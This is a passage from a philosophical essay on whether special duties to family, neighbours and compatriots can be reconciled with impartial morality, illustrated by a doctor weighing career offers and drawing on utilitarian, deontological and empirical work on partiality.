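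The general good can justify friendship and romantic love because very few people can live happily without them, and both are partial by nature. It can also justify gratitude to benefactors, because when people return favours, cooperation thrives and nobody has to put much effort into guarding against cheats. Singer treats duties to parents as duties of gratitude, since parents have usually done their children services "by the million". He sees confirmation in people's tendency to excuse those whose parents mistreated or abandoned them, which suggests that the duty depends more on gratitude than on kinship.

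The general good gives weaker support to duties to other relatives and neighbours. A sister who shared your childhood may be a source of lifelong support, but a cousin who rings after decades of silence to ask for a house loan has no better claim than an equally distant acquaintance. The cousin's claim is stronger in societies where relatives regularly rely on one another, as in parts of rural India. Living near people matters only because it makes friendship and mutual help more likely. Singer thinks neighbours in a suburb where people barely speak may owe each other little beyond things like calling the police about a burglar next door.

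He also holds that each tie justifies as much partiality as its benefits require "but no more". Parents must meet their children's needs and more important wants, and make them feel loved and safe, but they needn't buy them everything they ask for.

The test supports a duty of gratitude from the doctor to her father, but little duty to the townspeople, apart from those who are her friends or have helped her. It doesn't require her to take the clinic job, because she could show gratitude in other ways, such as paying for a carer, ringing every evening and flying home when he is worse. The test would support a much stronger duty if she had a four-year-old child she couldn't take with her, because a small child needs a parent's daily presence and money can't easily replace it.

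Another problem is that a practice can serve the general good even when a single act within it does not. An impartial observer may approve of a society in which grown children look after their parents, but that society would hardly change if one doctor went abroad instead. Rule consequentialists avoid this problem by judging acts by the rules that would work best if people generally accepted them. Singer and Hare judge each act by its own consequences, so the problem remains for them.

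### Juan, Linda and blameless wrongdoing

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton defends consequentialism by distinguishing thinking like a consequentialist from living the life that has the best consequences. Someone who weighed up every kindness could never form close relationships, and would lose most of the good they do. A "sophisticated consequentialist" therefore cultivates real love and loyalty, and acts from them directly. This person is still a consequentialist because they would try to change their way of life if they came to think it morally indefensible.

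In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are married but live apart for work and see each other every other week. One week Linda seems low, and Juan makes an extra trip to be with her. If he had sent the fare to Oxfam, it might have helped dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Suppose this would have done more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and any damage to the marriage. Railton accepts that, by his own consequentialist standard, Juan then does the wrong thing. But Juan would have had to be less devoted to Linda to send the money, and he might well then have done less good over his whole life.

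Derek Parfit calls such acts "blameless wrongdoing". *The Special Obligations Objection*, an article on a website that introduces utilitarianism, illustrates the idea with a parent who can save their own child or five other children. Saving the five is right, because each of them matters as much as the parent's child. But it is best for parents to love their children fiercely, and a parent who does will probably save their own. That act is wrong, but it comes from a motive we should encourage.

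Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says without contradiction that a person sometimes ought to become a friend even though this means "disposing oneself to do wrong". The encyclopedia objects that most people don't think of friendship as a source of wrongdoing, blameless or not. They think that Juan did nothing wrong by visiting his wife, and some would say that the parent who let their own child die to save five others did wrong. Deriving these duties from the general good explains why we shouldn't blame Juan, but it doesn't support the common-sense view that he did nothing wrong.

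### Acting where one's knowledge is best

In *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991), Frank Jackson tried to show that favouring one's family is often right by consequentialist standards. On his view, people should judge an act by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. We usually know far more about what our families and friends need, and can follow up one kindness with another, so our efforts for strangers are more likely to fail.

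He compares this with policing a football crowd. An inspector could tell every officer to go wherever they might do the most good, or could give each squad a sector of its own. The second plan often works better, because the squads get to know their part of the crowd and don't get in one another's way. Nobody has to think that the fans in one sector matter more than those in another. (Robert Goodin has given a similar account of duties to compatriots.)

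The doctor's choice shows how much difference uncertainty can make. Suppose she is sure that the clinic would do 30 units of good. The programme would do 120 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and leaving home would cost her 15 either way. If *p* is the probability of success, going abroad is better when:

120*p* − 15 > 30

This is true when *p* is greater than 0.375. If she thought the programme had a one in three chance of success, she should stay at home, and no special duty would be needed to explain why.

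This argument has an advantage over Railton's, because it implies that someone who stays for this reason does nothing wrong. But it depends on ignorance of what distant people need, and a career gives people time to learn. A donor may never find out what a distant village needs, whereas the doctor would meet her patients on the first day and know a great deal about them within a year. She would also join a programme whose staff already know the region. Jackson's reason is therefore much weaker for choosing a career than for deciding how to spend a free weekend.

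A sector plan also needs enough police in every sector. *The Special Obligations Objection* makes this point about children. Leaving each child to its own parents is a sensible way to share out a general duty, but if orphans or refugees have nobody to look after them, the duty to help them falls on everyone else. The strangers abroad may be in that position. If the town can find another doctor and the programme can't, the reasoning that normally keeps people in their own sector implies that this doctor should leave hers.

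### A career planned at leisure

On most of these arguments, people need not calculate because they are in a hurry or because love has already moved them to act. Career choices are not made in emergencies, and the doctor has weeks to consider the three offers, talk to colleagues, compare figures and visit the programme. She is about as close to Hare's critical level as people get. Singer's answer to Williams calls for the extra thought in this kind of situation, so a utilitarian who accepts it should expect her to think about strangers as well as her father before she signs a contract.

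Railton's standing condition has the same effect. Juan doesn't need to ask on every journey whether his life is defensible, but he has to ask sometimes, and choosing a career is an obvious time. Much more is also at stake in a career than in one train fare, which is a small amount to spend on a good marriage. If a daughter's devotion leads her to spend forty years where she does a quarter of the good she could do elsewhere, that loss counts too when we judge whether her devotion is, on the whole, for the best.

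Parfit's excuse would make staying blameless only if the doctor couldn't have acted better without losing a motive that it is good for her to have, whether or not she had to decide quickly. A parent at the scene of an accident may be unable to leave their child without ceasing to love it as a parent should. But people do emigrate and go on loving their fathers. If the doctor could do the same, her love for her father doesn't force her to stay, and her excuse is weaker than the parent's.

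The indirect defence still gives her some reasons to stay near home. People need close ties to remain healthy and motivated, and a doctor who was lonely abroad might give up early. On the figures above, if she came home with only a third of the work done, the clinic would have been the better choice. Hare's worry about personal involvement also still applies when she has time to think. Someone who finds a sick parent's house oppressive has a motive to believe impressive figures about a distant programme. A firm principle against leaving ailing parents would protect her from this self-deception, but it wouldn't help someone tempted to stay where life was comfortable.

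How far the defence reconciles the two claims therefore depends on how much the available jobs differ in the good they do. If someone is choosing between two office jobs that do about equal good, the 10 units for a parent nearby would settle the choice, and utilitarians and deontologists would give the same advice. The defence is weakest for people like the doctor, who could do several times as much good by leaving. It would need another 75 units in favour of the clinic, and nothing in Mill, Hare, Railton or Jackson suggests where they would come from.

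### Do impartial people care less for those close to them?

Researchers can test one version of Parr's worry, which is that people who care equally about everyone make cold friends and neglect their parents. Other people certainly suspect them of this. If the suspicion is correct, a utilitarian has a reason to discourage impartiality.

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, ran four online studies with 2,086 people in total. In the first, participants read about a woman who helped either a relative or a larger number of strangers. One version was about Janet, an engineer who could spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding homes after a flood. In the other, Susan could spend $2,000 on repairs to her grandson's car or on mosquito nets. The later studies used similar stories but asked participants to rate someone who had said what the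 woman *should* do. All ratings were on scales from 1 to 7.

The table gives each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Positive numbers mean participants gave higher ratings to the person who favoured family. The table leaves out about half the participants in the last three studies, who read a different kind of dilemma, about killing one person to save more.

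| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Good friend | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Good spouse | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Good boss | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Good political leader | −0.42 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.16 |

Participants consistently expected the impartial person to be a worse friend and spouse. They expected little difference in a boss, and in the first two studies they thought the impartial person would make a better president. When real money was at stake, they trusted both kinds of people equally. In the second study, they could send a partner up to 30 cents, and they sent about 18 cents on average whichever view the partner had expressed. However, *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* found in three experiments with 1,378 people that participants cooperated less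 with an impartial person because they saw that person as less warm.

These results describe reputations, since a participant who has read two sentences about someone can't know how that person treats a spouse. The impartial partners in the second and third studies had also said outright that other people's happiness was more important than any duties to a grandson, and many people with impartial views would put it more gently.

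Other studies asked impartial people about their own views. Psychologists call their outlook "impartial beneficence", which *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* describes as the view that we must give distant strangers as much moral weight as our closest relatives. *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies of 1,716 Americans. Participants said how much care people in various relationships ought to give each other, how much blame someone deserves for failing to give it, and how guilty they would feel if they failed to give it themselves. People who endorsed impartial beneficence showed more concern overall and spread it more evenly, caring more than average about distant people and no less about close ones.

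*Impartial Beneficence Trade-Offs* (Ragelis, 2026) seems to provide contrary evidence. In two large UK studies, presented at a psychology convention in Barcelona, people with impartial views were more willing to help a stranger instead of a friend when the stranger's need was greater.

The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Someone can believe that a mother and a stranger both deserve a great deal of care, but still has to choose when only one can have it. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of political views in which the kind of question affected the answers. Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues asked 899 Americans to rate their moral concern for different groups, and then to divide 100 points of concern among them. In the free ratings, liberals cared about a wider range of beings than conservatives did, without caring less about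 family and friends. When dividing the 100 points, liberals gave slightly fewer to family and friends than conservatives did, although every political group still put those closest to them first.

A working life is much more like the 100 points than the free ratings. The doctor may love her father as much as any daughter does, but she can't spend the same year both with him and with patients abroad. So the American results count against the idea that impartial people have colder feelings, but they don't show that such people give their families as much time as other people do.

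Surveys also can't show whether people live by their answers. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real behaviour by studying 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, along with each donor's closest friend or relative. It compared these pairs with 71 other adults and their closest friends or relatives. Participants chose, for example, whether their closest person should receive $145 or share $150 equally with someone more distant. The researchers picked one decision at random and paid out a tenth of the money.

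The kidney donors were more impartial than the other adults in 26 of 28 comparisons, yet the people closest to them were about as satisfied with the relationship as those in the comparison group. They scored 0.29 points lower on a scale from −4 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.07). The study had too few pairs to rule out modest harm to the relationships. It also found that donors' stated belief in impartial beneficence didn't predict how they divided the money, which is a reason for caution about every study that relies on stated beliefs.

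The researchers suggest that these relationships may do well because the donors' closest friends and relatives were also unusually generous to distant people. Someone who shares a donor's values is less likely to feel slighted when a stranger gets half the money. But each donor chose whom to name as their closest person, and both had to agree to take part, so the study probably missed relatives who resented the donor's generosity. The doctor's father didn't choose a daughter who shared his values, and losing her company for years would be a much greater sacrifice than losing a few dollars.

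## Do relationships create duties of their own?

On another view, the doctor's duty to her father is basic, so she owes him something because she is his daughter, whether or not the world goes better when daughters think so. Philosophers call this view non-reductionism, because it doesn't reduce special duties to general ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who reject it are now in the minority.

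### Ross's plural duties

W. D. Ross gave a classic statement of the view that relationships create duties of their own in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought people have a duty of benevolence to everyone, but also owe particular things to people they have made promises to or borrowed from, and to spouses, parents, friends and fellow countrymen. Each of these duties is prima facie, so none always comes first.

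The doctor therefore has duties to her father, her compatriots and the strangers abroad, and she must do whatever the weightiest one requires. As Lange notes, Ross did not allow for permissions, so the doctor couldn't choose the clinic just because she would rather live at home.

Ross gave no rule for weighing duties, and there may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the strongest duty may be self-evident once someone knows all the duties involved, but adds that self-evident things aren't always obvious. This is little help to someone comparing 10 units for her father with 120 for strangers.

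### Scheffler's argument

Ross's list also doesn't explain why being someone's daughter creates a duty when sharing a birthday with someone does not. Samuel Scheffler offered an explanation in "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), which the encyclopedia sets out in three steps:

1. We have good reason to value some of our relationships for their own sake, and not only for what we get out of them.
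2. Part of valuing a relationship in this way is seeing it as a source of special duties.
3. So we have good reason to see ourselves as having special duties.

The second step is the important one. If a man says he values a friendship, but his friend's illness gives him no more reason to act than a stranger's would, it is hard to see what he means by "values". The argument also applies to unchosen relationships, since the doctor can have good reason to value being her father's daughter.

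However, the conclusion is only that we have reason to *see* ourselves as bound. Hare could have agreed, since he thought the world goes better when people believe they have such duties. Scheffler needs the further claim that if we have good reason to value a relationship, the duties we see in it are real.

The encyclopedia tests the argument with an example. Your neighbours set up the West Side Reading Group, which meets every month at a coffee house. They declare that everyone in the area is a member and must attend some meetings, join in the discussions and recommend books. You never agreed to this. The group is a good one and you would benefit from taking part, so you seem to have reason to value your membership. But you would hardly be failing in a duty by staying at home.

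Scheffler could reply that a label from your neighbours does not amount to a relationship. You would more plausibly owe them something if you had gone to the meetings for ten years and they had come to count on you. This reply works well for the doctor's father, with whom she has shared much of her life, but less well for her compatriots, most of whom she has never met.

A relationship can be important to people without deserving their loyalty. Members of a white supremacist group may be devoted to one another, but it is hard to believe that their membership gives them extra moral duties. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, accept that some relationships are valuable for their own sake but argue that none is valuable unconditionally, so the responsibilities that relationships create are conditional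 too.

### Oneself, the relationship or the other person

If the duty is basic, it is still unclear what about the doctor's situation creates it. In *Partiality* (2013), Simon Keller compares three answers.

On the projects view, which draws on Bernard Williams, a daughter's special reason to care for her father comes from her own deepest commitments. Caring for him is part of what gives her life meaning, which explains why she has a reason that other people lack. But she may wrong her father if she gives up on him, whereas a person who gives up playing the drums wrongs nobody. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, accepts that projects and relationships can both justify partiality, but argues that there is an important asymmetry between the reasons they provide.

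In *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency*, Stroud (2010) explores a version in which people who share a project may favour one another, but only in ways that relate to the project. This seems too narrow for families. If the doctor and her father ran a clinic together, she could favour him in running it, but it isn't clear that she could favour him when he fell ill.

On the relationships view, the duty comes from the relationship itself. People do talk this way, as in "I have to pick her up from the airport because she is my mother". But if you save a drowning friend instead of a stranger, the view seems to imply that you do it because your friend's death would end the friendship, when surely you do it for your friend's sake.

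Keller therefore prefers the individuals view, on which the reason comes from the other person. Um's *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality* describes Keller's example of a pier with two levels. You are on the lower level with a life preserver, and Keller is above you, where he can see more. He tells you that someone is drowning, then that it is a good friend of yours, and finally that it is Donald. Keller thinks you fully understand why you are acting only when you hear Donald's name. In his view, Donald's need gives you a special reason to save him. Your friendship is an "enabler", a background condition that allows the need to give you that reason, and is not itself a reason.

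Um objects that only one person is in the water, so "Someone is drowning" is already enough reason to throw the life preserver. Partiality matters only if a stranger is drowning too. In that case, your friendship with Donald explains your choice, since as a human being he is worth no more than the stranger.

A compromise is to treat relationships as intensifiers, which strengthen reasons that everyone already has. The father's illness gives anyone a reason to help him, and the doctor's reason is stronger because she is his daughter. This fits the weighting version of nested partiality. Defenders still have to explain why a relationship strengthens a reason, and they need a different account of loyalty, since we have no general duty of loyalty to strangers that friendship could strengthen.

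### Lazar on betrayal

In *The Justification of Associative Duties*, Lazar (2016) criticises a common defence of special duties before offering his own explanation of them. According to that defence, relationships greatly improve people's lives and couldn't exist unless people recognised such duties.

He thinks this defence gets the strength of the duties wrong. Shared citizenship benefits millions of people a little, and those benefits could add up to more than the benefits of a close friendship. Duties to fellow citizens might then be stronger than duties to friends.

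The view that a relationship's duties exist only to make the relationship possible also fails when loyalty puts it at risk. Suppose your best friend adores her father, but he is involved in crimes that endanger her life. You may owe it to her to tell the police, even if she never speaks to you again. A duty that existed only to make the friendship possible couldn't require you to risk ending it.

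Lazar proposes instead that special duties are appropriate responses to the value a relationship already has. A woman who neglects her father harms him, as anyone who neglected him might, but she also betrays him. The possibility of betrayal makes the relationship a "moral amplifier" of the duties she would have to anyone.

Lazar, too, thinks that a special duty keeps its force when something outweighs it. He contrasts such a duty with a reason to watch a football match on a small television. That reason disappears once a large television is available.

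The weakness of this account is that people often have to know what they owe someone before they can tell what would betray that person. If the doctor talks to her father, arranges good care and flies home often, she may not be betraying him by going abroad. Lazar shows why a betrayal would be so serious, but not whether her leaving would be a betrayal.

### Does the duty depend on love?

Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, agrees that special duties are basic but restricts them to loving relationships. In her example, Felix has agreed to give a speech at a conference. If he tells the organisers that his mother is in hospital, they will normally excuse him. But they wouldn't if he meant that she works there until seven, or that she is ill but has a restraining order against him. Brogaard concludes that being her son isn't enough, and that it also matters whether his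 visit would help her and whether he cares about helping her.

Brogaard holds that a relationship between two capable adults is loving only if both deeply want to promote each other's interests and to respect each other's most important values. Her account avoids a problem for views that base duties on a person's sense of who they are. In her example, Lucy builds her life around being Rick's partner, while Rick abuses her and doesn't care about her. If Lucy's identity created duties, she would owe Rick loyalty and he would owe her nothing. On Brogaard's view, she owes him no special loyalty because the relationship isn't loving.

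The requirement that love be mutual applies only between capable adults, so the doctor would still have duties to her father if dementia left him unable to care about her interests. But Brogaard's account seems to make it too easy to escape a duty by ceasing to love. It implies that the doctor would no longer have any special duties to her father if she became indifferent to him while he still loved her. Lazar thinks that in a similar case, where a grown son rejects his father, the father still has his duties to his son, since the son "cannot wipe his father's moral slate clean".

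The accounts also differ in how many rings of nested partiality they can cover. Some entries in the table are inferences, because these philosophers mostly discuss families and friends.

| Account | Father | Townspeople | Compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects view | If he is central to her life | If serving the town is | If serving the country is |
| Scheffler | Yes | Where she has ties worth valuing | If shared citizenship is worth valuing for itself |
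| Keller | Yes | Those she knows | Doubtful, as she can't think of most of them individually |
| Lazar | Yes | Those with whom she has valuable ties | Yes, if their institutions are just |
| Brogaard | If the relationship is loving | Friends, and perhaps members of a close group | Doubtful |

Lazar argues that compatriots also have duties to one another, because citizens of a liberal state achieve something valuable together when they maintain institutions that treat each of them justly. Brogaard thinks her account can extend to groups such as a basketball team, whose members don't need to care about one another as much as parents care about their children. Her account would be much harder to extend to a whole country.

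### How a special duty can be stronger

In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1994) describes several ways people ordinarily take special duties to be stronger than general ones. Special duties can require greater sacrifices. Lazar gives the example of a house in the path of a bushfire. The risk of going in might be too great for you to have a duty to save a stranger's baby, but you could still have a duty to save your own.

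Special duties also often take priority when they conflict with general ones. If your brother and a stranger need the same help and you can help only one, you may have a duty to help your brother, sometimes even if the stranger's need is more urgent.

More controversially, a special duty may affect whether other duties can be overridden. Brogaard describes Henrietta, who steals drugs to save her sister-in-law's life after failing to raise the money. Some people would excuse this theft but not one committed for a stranger. It may also be harder to justify harming a relative. Scheffler notes that if a runaway trolley must hit either your brother or a stranger, many people would think you should steer it away from your brother. By the same reasoning, the doctor might think she could justify taking the painkiller company's job to pay for her father's treatment, but not to pay for a stranger's.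 A deontologist with a strict constraint against harm would disagree.

For the three original offers, what matters is how much weight her duty to her father has in a conflict. Suppose she owes extra only to him, and *w* is the number by which she multiplies his benefit. The clinic beats the programme abroad only if:

10*w* + 20 > 120

So *w* must be greater than 10. If she also gave the townspeople three times the weight of strangers, 10*w* + 60 would have to be greater than 120, so *w* would only need to be greater than 6. Whether she should stay may therefore depend on both how much she owes her father and how many rings her special duties reach. Jeske (2024) argues in *The scope and limits of partiality* that the reasons to care for intimates are fundamental but don't by themselves justify the way people favour them, because the reasons to help people in need are fundamental too.

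### Ties that nobody chose

Voluntarists object that a relationship can't impose duties on people who did nothing to take them on. Special duties can be a heavy burden, and voluntarists argue that nobody should have to carry one against their will. A promise avoids this objection because the person who makes it chooses to be bound. But as Scheffler points out, children can't choose to enter or leave their relationship with their parents, and the same is true of siblings.

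One reply is that people consent without saying so. John Locke thought that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country's territory tacitly consents to obey its government. But A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for it, know how to refuse, and can refuse without serious harm to themselves. A child eating dinner at home meets none of these conditions, so on Simmons's account the child's silence is not consent.

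A looser version of this reply is that people take on duties through commitments that build up over many years. This suits friendship, since few friends make each other a formal promise. It may also suit a daughter who has let her father rely on her throughout her adult life. But it can't explain a child's duty to a parent she has never encouraged to rely on her. Scheffler notes that it is also an odd account of parenthood, because we don't usually think parents have duties to their children only if they have committed themselves to putting the children first.

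Other philosophers deny that special duties require consent. Ronald Dworkin argued that membership of a group can create such duties if its members regard their responsibilities as special to the group, owe them personally to one another, and act from equal concern for all members. The white supremacists could meet those conditions. Michael Hardimon added that the role must be one that people would accept on reflection because it is meaningful, rational or good. That excludes the supremacists but not the reading group, which most people would judge to be good.

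Michael Sandel argued that some ties are part of who we are, so it makes no sense to imagine a self that chooses them from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that families shape people, but can shape them badly, and that a woman born into a sexist culture doesn't have a duty to obey men.

A better reply is that people have unchosen duties anyway. Almost nobody thinks your duty to help a drowning stranger depends on your having agreed to it. Voluntarists accept this, because they object only to unchosen duties beyond those owed to everyone. But if need alone can create a duty without consent, they can't reject the daughter's duty just because she didn't choose it. They would have to show that birth and upbringing are the wrong kind of ground for a duty. The reading group's claim is easy to reject because it rests only on the neighbours' declaration, but a father has usually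 done far more than make a declaration.

### What grown children owe their parents

Suppose the doctor's father gets worse, needs someone with him all day, and asks her to give up medicine to look after him. How much she owes him depends on why she owes him anything. Keller's "Four Theories of Filial Duty" (2006) considers four explanations.

On the debt theory, she should repay what her parents spent on raising her. The voluntarist objection is strongest against this theory, since she never asked for the loan. A debt also has a fixed size, so she could pay for a nurse until she had paid it off and then owe her parents nothing more. A child whose upbringing was expensive would also owe more than one whose parents were poor but just as devoted.

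Gratitude, which Singer favours, doesn't require consent. If a stranger pulls you from a river while you're unconscious, you owe them thanks even though you never asked for help. But you wouldn't have to give up your career if they later asked you to. Parents do far more for their children than a rescuer does, so the doctor may owe her parents more, but she could still show her gratitude without leaving medicine.

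A third theory treats duties to parents like duties between friends, which depend on how close the friends are now. It would require little of her if she and her father had drifted apart. Keller rejects this theory because duties to parents seem weightier and less voluntary than duties to friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he may be underestimating friendship, since many people expect a great deal from their friends.

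Keller's own theory is that parents and children can give each other "special goods", which they could get from almost nobody else. Medical care, money and physical help are generic goods that a professional could provide. But only the doctor can be the child her father raised who keeps in touch and comes home for Christmas. Keller argues that being the only person who can provide an important good is a reason to provide it, and that the relationship makes the reason stronger.

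This suggests she should spend time with her father but could leave much of the nursing to others. She probably wouldn't have to give up her career, though she might have to turn down a job that kept her abroad all year. Um doubts that the two kinds of good separate so neatly. When a daughter washes her father or brings him his medicine, the care may mean something to him that the same care from a nurse would not. If so, hiring a nurse would leave him with less than Keller's division suggests.

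The special goods theory also risks becoming the view it was meant to replace, since a utilitarian can also count benefits that only a daughter can provide. Keller differs from the utilitarian in claiming that the relationship strengthens the daughter's reason to provide those benefits, but a voluntarist can still ask why a relationship the daughter didn't choose should strengthen her reason.

Brogaard's account limits what the doctor's father may ask of her. In Brogaard's example, a father knows his son would be better off as a lawyer, but the son has his heart set on becoming a chicken farmer. She thinks respecting the son's deepest values should usually come first. Her example concerns a child's own good, not a parent's need, but she holds that people in a loving relationship must give serious weight to each other's values whenever they make decisions that affect the other. If medicine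 is at the centre of the doctor's life, her father owes it to her to consider that before asking her to give it up.

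## Does a person owe their working life to their community or country?

The doctor will never meet most of her compatriots, so any special claim they have on her work must rest on something other than the love and shared years that tie her to her father. The strength of that claim matters because giving compatriots slightly more weight can move the ministry post from last place to first among her options.

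### Compatriots as patients on a doctor's list

The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, accepts that people have special duties to compatriots, but thinks these are general duties shared out for efficiency. His reasoning is like Jackson's about policing a football crowd. Goodin compares citizens to hospital patients, who do better with one doctor in charge than with a small share of every doctor's time. A crowded beach is also safer with an appointed lifeguard than with hundreds of would-be rescuers. The lifeguard's special duty gets its force entirely from the general duty shared by everyone on the beach. Goodin thinks national borders work in the same way, by giving each person a state to look after them.

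His account explains why states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Under international law, a state may tax citizens who live abroad on what they earn there, but not foreigners who live abroad. It may let a factory's fumes damage its own citizens' property, but not property across the border. A simple preference for compatriots would not predict this. If a state is responsible for its citizens' welfare, however, it can ask them for sacrifices that benefit the group as a whole, but it has no such authority over people in another state's care.

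Goodin rejects the idea that compatriots have special duties to each other because they all gain from cooperating. That idea would exclude a citizen with a severe disability who will always need more than they can contribute, and include a foreign worker who has contributed for years. On his own account, a state can't drop people because they are expensive to help, and refugees are everyone's responsibility, like a patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error.

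This account is about states and their officials, and it gives less guidance to someone choosing a job. The lifeguard's special duty begins with the appointment, and the doctor has no appointment yet. She will become responsible for her compatriots' health if she joins the ministry, or for the programme's patients if she goes abroad. She cannot use either duty to choose between the offers, because each duty begins only once she has accepted.

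### When the lists are uneven

Sharing out responsibility works only if each state has the resources to look after its own people. Goodin admits that many lack them, and concludes that in the present world it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to put compatriots first.

Singer applies this conclusion to individuals, arguing that until states redistribute their resources, people in rich countries should use their own money where it does the most good. When he wrote, $1,000 would barely support a family for a month in a rich country, but was three times the average annual income in some poor countries. The same argument applies to a doctor's time. If a hospital assigned five patients to one doctor and five hundred to another, the first doctor could hardly justify spending a free afternoon rechecking her own five on the grounds that the others weren't assigned to her.

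Goodin puts more emphasis on politics. He thinks one of our more important duties is to get our whole community to help, instead of each trying to do everything alone. The doctor might be able to do this from the ministry, if it had any influence over foreign aid. But her figures for the ministry post include no benefit to strangers, so she would need evidence that she could change policy.

Christopher Wellman has suggested three impartial reasons to worry more about inequality within a society than between societies. First, large gaps in wealth can undermine political equality among citizens. Second, inequality is bad mainly when it leads to oppression, which can happen only between people who have some relationship. Third, people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with those around them. Karl Marx illustrated this last point with a small house that satisfies its owner until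 someone builds a palace next door.

Singer gives these reasons some weight but thinks they are limited. People in rural Mississippi probably don't compare their incomes with New Yorkers', while many Mexicans in Tijuana do compare themselves with people across the border. More importantly, some poverty is absolute. Someone who is malnourished and has no medical care is badly off whatever the neighbours have, and Singer thinks helping that person is more urgent than narrowing the gap between people in palaces and people in adequate houses.

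Wellman's reasons also apply only to work that reduces inequality. They would support the ministry post if the doctor's job were to open clinics in poor districts, but not if it were to improve everyone's health by the same amount.

### Inherited roles and debts

On these arguments, compatriots matter only because favouring them serves the general good. Alasdair MacIntyre describes a more basic tie. In a passage Singer quotes, MacIntyre writes that people inherit "debts, inheritances, rightful expectations and obligations" from their family, city, tribe and nation, and that these are their moral starting point.

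*Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (MacIntyre, 1984) sets out the case for loyalty to one's community or country without fully endorsing it. On this account, people learn morality from a particular community, enjoy the goods of its way of life, and rely on its members to keep them from doing wrong. If they would lose their moral bearings without that community, they can't treat loyalty to it as a rival to morality. People also understand their lives as part of their country's history, and someone who ignores that history won't know which benefits they should be grateful for or which crimes they should help to make amends for.

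If earlier generations built the public hospitals where the doctor trained, she might reasonably feel that she has joined a project and should help continue it. But she has inherited other roles too, as a daughter and as a member of her town, and the argument does not rank them. Her inheritance could even be a reason to work abroad. If her country once colonised the region where the programme works, she may share a debt to the people there.

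MacIntyre concedes that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger", because a patriot can oppose a particular government but not abandon the nation as a historical project. His example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot who worked inside Nazi Germany to replace Hitler without destroying the country. To do so he had to appear loyal, which helped the Nazis. But MacIntyre thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because it leaves every tie open to criticism and so may dissolve ties that people need. He also thinks modern bureaucratic states tend to reduce the bonds between citizens to self-interest. The more a country is like that, the less this argument can support a duty to work for it.

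### Nationality and reasonable partiality

David Miller defends a more moderate view. Like Scheffler, he bases special duties on relationships that are valuable in themselves and partly consist in having such duties. These relationships must also not be inherently unjust.

A nation may not satisfy these conditions, since most of its members never meet. Thomas Hurka compares nations with families by how close the members are and how much good the relationship has produced. He thinks Canadians are much closer to their families than to their fellow citizens, but that the rule of law and public health care have done each of them about as much good as their families have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these benefits don't make nationality valuable in itself. Its value must come from taking part in a community that creates such benefits over generations. This reply helps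 Miller's case, but makes the value of nationality depend on how much people actually take part.

Nils Holtug objects that if you can rescue only one of two children, it would be obscene to ask their nationalities first. Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, replies that this misunderstands nationality, because compatriots are committed to one another and expect that commitment in return. He grants that it would be bizarre to rescue a Swede first if being Swedish meant only liking pickled herring and IKEA furniture. Many people will still agree with Holtug about the children, who are too young to have made any such commitment. Miller's reply is more convincing for adults who have paid taxes for decades to support one another's hospitals.

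Miller also denies that a person's need gives everyone an equally strong reason to help. He imagines hearing about Ismail, who is malnourished in a refugee camp in Mogadishu. Before deciding how strong a reason he has to donate, Miller would want to know who caused Ismail's situation, whether others will help, and whether any of them have a special duty to. These are sensible questions, but the answers may not excuse the doctor from helping. If those responsible for the strangers abroad have failed them, she could still be one of the few people able to help.

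Miller thinks partiality towards compatriots is reasonable only if people balance it against duties of global justice, such as respecting human rights, but he doesn't think global duties always take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pandemic with scarce vaccine. It seems permissible for a country to vaccinate all its own citizens who are at serious risk before sending doses abroad, even if some foreigners are at greater risk. This example gives some support to taking the ministry post if the doctor's work there would prevent serious illness. It gives much less if her compatriots would gain only shorter waits for minor operations while the programme's patients were dying.

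Even if people have a duty to their compatriots, it may not require a particular job. Lazar's *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots* defends, among others, a duty to protect and improve the institutions that citizens share. A doctor at the ministry could do that, but so could a teacher, a judge, or an engineer who votes carefully and pays her taxes.

### Helping people nearby

People in the same town are more likely to know one another than people in the same country. Pearlman argues in *Solidarity Over Charity* that this closeness can justify helping locally even when money would do more good elsewhere. Her model is mutual aid, in which neighbours exchange money, goods, services and care. Unlike a charity, a mutual aid network has no fixed division between givers and receivers. A well-off elderly person might need someone to collect a prescription, and a working-class neighbour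 with a truck might help a richer one move house.

In her main example, you meet a homeless man called John on a freezing day. He tells you the emergency shelter is closed until evening. You could spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him, or send it abroad to deworm nine children. Pearlman thinks buying John the food is not only permissible but good, and that taking out your phone and donating the money abroad instead would insult him.

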